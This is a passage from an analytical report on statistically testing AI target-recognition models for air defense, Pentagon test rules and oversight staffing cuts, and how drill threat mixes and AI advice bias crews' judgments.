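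The guidebook describes several limits of simulation. A convincing simulation runs the weapon's actual software in real time, so the government has to buy the rights to that software and retain people who can work with it. Small errors in the timing of sensor inputs can change the results. A model may react to features of the data that no human would notice, and a simulator's designers can easily leave such features out. Statistical methods can check a simulation against a small number of live tests, but they cannot show that it is accurate in conditions those tests never covered.

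A million simulated passes can put a tight bound on the false alarm rate in simulation while the real rate is much higher. Suppose a simulator reproduces the conditions of 99.9% of real friendly passes, and the model makes no errors in a million simulated passes. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of three in a million. If the model wrongly flags 5% of the remaining real passes, its true false alarm rate is at least one in 20,000, about 17 times higher than that bound. In 2003 the missing 0.1% might have been interference between Patriot radars, which a simulator would include only if its designers had thought of it.

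Synthetic training and test images raise the same difficulty. The guidebook suggests using principal components analysis to compare the main patterns of variation in the real and synthetic data, and treating a large difference as a warning. Similar patterns are weaker evidence, because developers typically don't know in advance which features a model will rely on.

### What the Pentagon's rules require

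The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on December 9, 2024, contains the main rules for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It focuses on models that learn from labeled examples, as target recognition models usually do. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature.

The manual separates four kinds of data. Developers train the model on one set and tune it on a second. They share a third, the test set, with the testers. The fourth is an independent test set that the developers never see, which protects against the reuse problem. It must be "operationally representative", include kinds of examples that are new to the model, and allow for erroneous inputs. The manual also requires a test strategy to include measures "such as accuracy, precision, and recall". Testers could use those three measures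 to calculate the share of each class in a two-class test, although the manual doesn't instruct them to.

"Representative" could cover the proportions of hostile, friendly and civil objects, but the manual doesn't specify any. It suggests judging a dataset by, for example, how closely the data match the operating environment. A tester could meet that criterion with realistic terrain, weather and sensors and still include a hostile object in every scene.

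The Department of Defense guidebook of February 2025 gives non-binding guidance on developmental tests, which engineers run before a system is finished. The guidance includes checking whether data are representative in the "frequency and co-occurrence of categories and situations". If the categories are hostile, friendly and civil, this means checking that their proportions match those in the field, though the guidebook does not explicitly apply the check to them.

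The guidebook also warns about "giraffing", in which a model reports giraffes in pictures that have none because giraffes were too common in its training data. A model trained mostly on scenes with attackers could similarly report attackers that aren't there. The guidebook's advice on dividing data does not prevent this. Developers commonly set aside 10% to 30% of their examples for testing, and the guidebook recommends that the parts be statistically similar. A test set taken from hostile-heavy data will therefore be hostile-heavy too, and the precision measured on it will be higher than the model's precision on an ordinary watch. Developers would need a separately collected test set to detect the difference.

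Autonomous weapons also have to comply with Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, and the guidebook describes a formal review before fielding. A separate guidebook on developmental tests of autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) covers the directive.

NATO's 2021 principles for responsible use of AI call for testing within well-defined uses and for steps to limit bias in datasets, but they are too general to determine how many airliners a test should include.

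Explicitly asking for field proportions in test sets would only partly fix the problem, because of the sample-size limits described above. A more useful rule would require testers to publish the number of independent examples of each class and the expected false alarms per day at field proportions. Neither the manual nor the guidebook requires both numbers.

### Fewer independent testers since 2025

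DOT&E, the office that wrote the manual, has since lost much of its staff. It reviews the services' test plans and results but does not usually run tests itself, and it asked for representative numbers of friendly aircraft in Patriot tests. On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts in a memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), which described some of the office's functions as redundant and not required by law. According to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), the office was to shrink from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members.

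Staffing has recovered a little since, as tables in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) show.

| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian positions | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Of these, air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Of these, naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |

A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) gives a starting figure of 126 positions, citing the same review. The two counts probably use different definitions. According to GAO, the number of weapon programs the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, for several reasons.

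GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity. Staff told GAO that they now had more programs, or programs outside their expertise, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. They also lost access to contractor-managed test data for about two months. Former officials told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer. The services still do their own testing, and none of these sources connects the cuts to a particular failure in target recognition. But a shortage of friendly aircraft in a test is easy to overlook, because the weapon can still pass.

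Many newer programs get little of this scrutiny. The Pentagon's "middle tier" route lets programs skip some of the traditional steps to field weapons faster. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that only 15 of roughly 110 of these programs were on the office's list in February 2026.

Outsiders can also check less than before. By July 31, 2026, all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, according to Senator Warren's office. Members of Congress have demanded an explanation, as Terrill (2026) describes in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. Outsiders know from DOT&E's public reports that it found Patriot training inadequate in one test after another.

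Congress has pushed back through the defense act for fiscal 2026, which requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. In June 2026 the office was analyzing its own staffing and workload. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) called on the Pentagon to update its test policies, but Senator Warren's office wrote in August 2026 that the Pentagon had not yet acted on any of the review's 13 recommendations.

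The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which issues guidance on testing AI, used to report to the deputy secretary and now sits inside the research and engineering branch. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), a senior official of the office argues that the change lets it move faster, while some analysts had feared it would sideline the office's work. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office that oversees responsible military use of AI had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026.

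In *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, Vincent (2026) reports on a November 2026 memo meant to shorten the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones. These weapons may have to work among friendly and civilian drones, so their false alarm rates matter as much as Patriot's. Faster approval doesn't have to make testing worse, but it is hard to fit 123,000 independent friendly passes into a short test.

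### Published results from the field

Patriot's record in Iraq in 2003 is old, and the system's software followed written rules rather than learning from examples, but the record covers both kinds of error. Patriot's nine interceptions in nine attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%. Two friendly aircraft were lost in about 41,000 flights. If each flight were an independent trial, the 95% range for the loss rate would run from about one in 170,000 to one in 5,700, a thirtyfold spread even with data from a whole war.

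Published figures for learned models can be harder to interpret. In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for the algorithms of Project Maven, a Pentagon program that finds objects in images and video. In snow, the algorithms were correct less than 30% of the time. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are out of date.

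The 60% appears to be a hit rate. An analyst would also need the false alarm rate to judge how far to trust a "tank" label. Suppose there are 10 tanks among 10,000 vehicles, and the software finds six of them. If it also mislabels 1% of the other vehicles as tanks, about 6% of its "tank" labels are right, compared with about 86% if it mislabels one in 10,000.

A 2021 Air Force example involves a change in how the target looked rather than in the mix of cases. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence official, described an experimental program trained to find a missile from one viewing angle. Given images from another sensor at a steeper angle, it was right about 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence. More test images from the original angle would have narrowed the margin of error around its score but would not have revealed the problem.

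## Choosing the mix of threats and friendly aircraft for crews who work with AI

A model can work through 123,000 friendly tracks in one test, but a crew's training time is limited. At a realistic ratio of 4,000 friendly tracks to every hostile one, a crew that sees 100 tracks an hour would meet a hostile track about once every 40 hours, so practicing 50 attacks would take about a year of full-time training. Packing the attacks closer together teaches a crew to fight, but it may also lead them to expect attacks too often.

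Some published shooting drills present threats very close together. The drill in *Examining cognition in action* had 25 pictures of armed attackers and five of unarmed people, each on screen for one second. With five chances to hold fire, a soldier's score for restraint could change only in steps of 20 percentage points. *Heart rate of fire*, a study of simulated shooting decisions, used 29 hostile and 37 harmless actors. The researchers chose the high hostile share to build a strong urge to fire. That suits an experiment on whether people can stop themselves from firing, but a trainer who copied the mix for everyday practice might build the same urge.

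### Options for the training schedule

Trainers could run threat-rich drills to practice the mechanics of fighting and separate drills to practice identifying tracks. Studying only harmless objects can help with identification. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training*, novices trained only on 14 kinds of permitted item and then searched simulated bags. The training made them better at telling targets from harmless items, whereas changing how often targets appear mostly changes how readily people report one. An air defense crew could study how airliners, patrol planes and returning jets behave in the same way. The benefit may be smaller than in baggage screening, because a friendly jet can fly like an attacker.

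General exercises in self-restraint look less promising. A randomized trial, *Can cognitive training capitalise on near transfer effects?*, found limited evidence that practice in holding back responses carried over to other tasks. Judgment drills should therefore use the crew's own console and realistic tracks. But Son and colleagues found that people carry a criterion from one search to another when the two look alike, so a threat-rich drill on the same console could affect the judgment drill. Trainers could use this carryover by running a scored drill full of friendly aircraft as the last drill before a quiet watch, though crews would then miss some more threats.

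Drills in which the right answer is to hold fire can expose mistakes that other drills miss. In *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, 24 trainees each faced three role players. All 24 fired at the armed attacker, six fired at an aggressive but unarmed person, and two fired at a passive, unarmed person. If the drill had included only the armed attacker, every trainee would have had a perfect record. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a drill needs harmless tracks that look alarming as well as easy ones. They do not show that practicing with such tracks prevents mistakes. Crews also shouldn't be able to guess the answer, as they could if every aircraft eventually flew away.

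Another option is a long, quiet watch with unannounced events. Airports do something similar with threat image projection, in which software adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this makes threats more frequent, gives screeners feedback and measures their performance. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people found 75.6% of rare targets when researchers mixed in extra known targets and 68.0% when they didn't.

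False alarms did not rise measurably in those experiments, but they were so rare that a small increase would have been hard to detect. On a watch with 4,000 friendly tracks, raising the false alarm rate from 1.0% to 1.1% means four more false alarms. The extra targets also helped when people got no feedback on them, apparently because people came to think that targets were more common. A crew that already expects too many attackers needs to learn that they are less common, so its unannounced events should include friendly aircraft that look hostile, such as a descending jet with a dead transponder. The letter-search experiments did not test this approach. Trainers should also keep invented tracks off consoles that can fire, because a crew might launch at one or dismiss a real missile as a test.

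Telling crews the real proportions would be much cheaper. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (Tai, Grange and Honey, 2026) tested this approach with 48 students who played firefighters in a virtual burning building. Each mission had 25 gas cylinders, and the students had to remove the explosive ones. Half the students trained with an average of two explosive cylinders per mission and half with an average of six. Before the test, the researchers truthfully told them whether the number would rise, fall or stay about the same.

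Students who had trained with six explosive cylinders and then heard that there were "far fewer" still removed more harmless cylinders than students who had trained with two explosive ones. An alarm and the threat of an explosion did not change this result. When the test had six explosive cylinders, earlier training made no difference.

The experiment had only 12 students in each group. They got no feedback during the test, and removing a harmless cylinder wasted little more than their time. "Far fewer" is also less precise than a number. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on a briefing to undo the effects of a threat-heavy drill. Instructions did change people's answers in the experiment by Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff, but its participants had not already practiced with a different mix.

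Scoring can offset a threat-rich mix, but it has to penalize wrongful engagements much more heavily than misses. The postwar Patriot scoring card penalized them only about twice as heavily. If a watch has 4,000 friendly tracks for every hostile one, and a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrongful engagement, the crew should require a likelihood ratio (β) of 40 before engaging. For the same β to be right in a drill with equal numbers of hostile and friendly tracks, a wrongful engagement must lose the crew 40 times as many points as a miss.

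With the Patriot card's penalties and equal numbers of threats and friendly aircraft, the threshold β is about 2. A crew with a d′ of 4.65 that kept this threshold on watch would call about 66 of every 10,000 friendly tracks hostile, instead of 9.

A penalty of 40 to 1 would train crews to a β of 40, which would make them hold their fire too often in a real raid. If half the tracks were hostile and a miss was still 100 times as bad, β should be 0.01. Since no single threshold suits both a quiet watch and a raid, crews need practice in changing theirs. Tai and colleagues suggest regularly varying the number of hazards in training, and they cite earlier work in which this made people rely less on old expectations. Of the options, this one best fits the arithmetic and the experiments, though nobody has shown that it works for air defense crews.

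### Crews and classifiers compared

Training on too many threats can bias a crew and a classifier in the same direction, but the remedies differ.

| | Crew | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Where the expectation comes from | Drills, briefings, orders, rank and fear | Class proportions and weights in training |
| How to find out what it is | Indirectly, from the crew's decisions | From training records and tests |
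| How to correct it | Retraining with feedback | A formula, if someone knows the proportions in the field |
| What happens when a raid begins | The crew adjusts by itself, perhaps too much or too little | Nothing, unless the system receives new proportions |
| What it can do with a doubtful track | Ask for more information or wait | Give a score, plus any checks its designers provided |
| How far one error spreads | Often to one crew, though shared orders can mislead many | To every console with the same software |

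Engineers can adjust a classifier for a quiet watch on every console with one update, but changing the mix in a crew's drills changes only one source of the crew's expectations. On the Vincennes, more practice with airliners would not have removed the July 4 warning, the "assumed enemy" label or the crew's readiness to accept one sailor's wrong reports. Commanders would have had to correct the order behind the label, and trainers would have had to teach the crew to question a confident colleague.

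A crew's flexibility can also be an advantage, because an officer who learns that eight jets are about to land can change the crew's expectations within seconds. A classifier can use that information only if its designers gave it a way to.

Crews can also gather more evidence. Suppose a track has a 2.4% chance of being hostile, and the crew calls headquarters or challenges the pilot by radio. An answer with a likelihood ratio of 20 in favor of hostile would raise the chance to 33%, and an equally strong answer against it would lower the chance to about 0.1%. Sometimes waiting is enough, as it probably would have been for the Tornado in 2003. But if the track is a real missile, a crew that waits may lose its last chance to shoot, so drills need to teach crews how long they can wait for each kind of track.

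Crews who work with a classifier also have to know what ratio of friendly to hostile aircraft its score is based on. Suppose engineers have corrected a raw score of 99.99% for a watch in which friendly aircraft outnumber attackers 4,000 to 1, so the screen shows 71%. If the crew discounts the score again because attackers are rare, it will put the chance that the track is hostile at about 0.06% and ignore it, even though the track is probably hostile. If the engineers have not corrected the score but the crew assumes they have, the crew will believe far too many alarms.

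### When crew and model make the same mistake

A second check helps most when it makes errors on different tracks from the first. Suppose a crew and a model each label 99% of hostile tracks and 1% of friendly tracks as hostile, and a ship fires only when both label a track hostile. The value of their agreement then depends on the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always occur on the same tracks.

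| Correlation between errors | Friendly tracks that both call hostile, per 4,000 | Joint "hostile" calls that are right, at 1 to 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 4.6% |
| 1 | 40 | 2.4% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the crew approves half of the model's false alarms, even though it is 99% accurate on its own.

If the crew and the model learned from the same threat-rich scenarios, both may lean toward "hostile" on the same ambiguous tracks. Correcting the model's class proportions would remove one cause of this shared bias, but it would not help when a dead transponder makes a friendly jet look suspicious to both. A model can also learn human mistakes from its training labels. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, warn that people who label data miss rare events too often and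 that a model can learn from those wrong labels.

No public study measures this correlation for an air defense crew and its software, but research on other tasks suggests that shared errors are common. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items. Combining their answers raised accuracy by just 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people and language models tended to make errors in the same direction in its forecasting data, and that prompting the models to reason differently did not reliably change that.

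People may also fail to account for the overlap. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this correlation neglect and recommends training AI to predict what people miss instead of what they already know. For air defense, that could mean training the AI on more of the friendly aircraft that crews misjudge. Engineers would then have to allow for the changed proportions in the training data, including the larger share of look-alikes among friendly aircraft.

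### Experiments with AI advice

A skewed model may also change what its users expect. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), von Felten, Schöning and colleagues asked 46 people to decide whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, and told them that dengue was very rare in Europe. Each person judged 60 patients with an aid trained on equal numbers of each disease, and 60 with an aid trained on about nine times as many dengue cases as cold and influenza cases combined. Both aids gave correct advice half the time.

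Advice from the dengue-heavy aid doubled the odds that people would choose dengue over a cold, compared with advice from the balanced aid. People's first answers, which they gave before seeing the advice on each patient, also drifted toward dengue over time. Yet they seemed to trust the dengue-heavy aid less. When their first answer was wrong and the aid was right, they switched to the right answer 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced aid.

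If the same happened in air defense, a crew could distrust a model trained on too many attackers and still come to expect too many attackers. The evidence for this drift is tentative because the researchers added that analysis after registering their plan. The patients shown with the dengue-heavy aid also seem to have included more dengue cases, so people may have been responding partly to the patients themselves.

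Military training may help people resist bad advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) had 236 West Point cadets identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shapes of their wings and tails. The cadets then saw advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. On the easier trials with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. When only trials with wrong advice were counted, the adjusted rates were about 8% and 18%.

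The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice trials right, while the public got 52%, about the same as guessing. The gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but the trial counts suggest that this figure includes trials where the person's first answer already matched the advice.

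The experiment did not vary the share of enemy aircraft, and it lasted only ten trials. An operator whose aid has been right for months may be less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people were more likely to accept wrong advice uncritically when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. That is a reason to include some wrong labels from the model in drills, but few enough that crews still act on the correct ones.

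People can also underuse a good aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020), people working with an aid that had a d′ of 3 combined its judgments with their own much less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) tested an earlier explanation, that people move their criterion in the direction of the aid's advice but not far enough.

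In the largest recent study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), 416 people made 35,613 judgments on tasks that included checking AI output. With AI assistance, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. An air defense test that reported only the team's accuracy could therefore hide that crews were correcting fewer of the AI's errors.

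Research on rare targets comes mostly from cancer screening. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017, *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*) ran experiments with rare and common cancers to test whether people rely too much on a detection aid. Correct cues from such aids help people find cancers, but wrong cues worsen their performance. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) describes a study in which radiologists handled an AI's false alarms well but searched less thoroughly when it wrongly flagged nothing. Air defense crews might not handle false alarms as well, because a radiologist can inspect the original image, while a crew often sees only data that the same system has processed.

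Hiding the model's doubtful answers does not solve the problem. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that doing so in a clinical task limited the harm from wrong predictions but increased misses.

Having people make their own judgment before they see the AI's seems more promising. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) found fewer misses, without more false alarms, when people searched the image before they saw the aid's cues. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly favors combining independent human and AI judgments over giving people the AI's advice. In air defense, one operator could classify slower aircraft before seeing the model's label. A crew with ten seconds to stop a missile could not do this. It also would not correct errors in the sensor data, such as those caused by a broken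 transponder.

Trainers could measure how much the crews' errors overlap with the model's by having crews judge recorded tracks without the model, running the model on the same tracks, and counting the friendly aircraft that both classify as hostile. Those aircraft would be good candidates for the next drill and for the model's training data.
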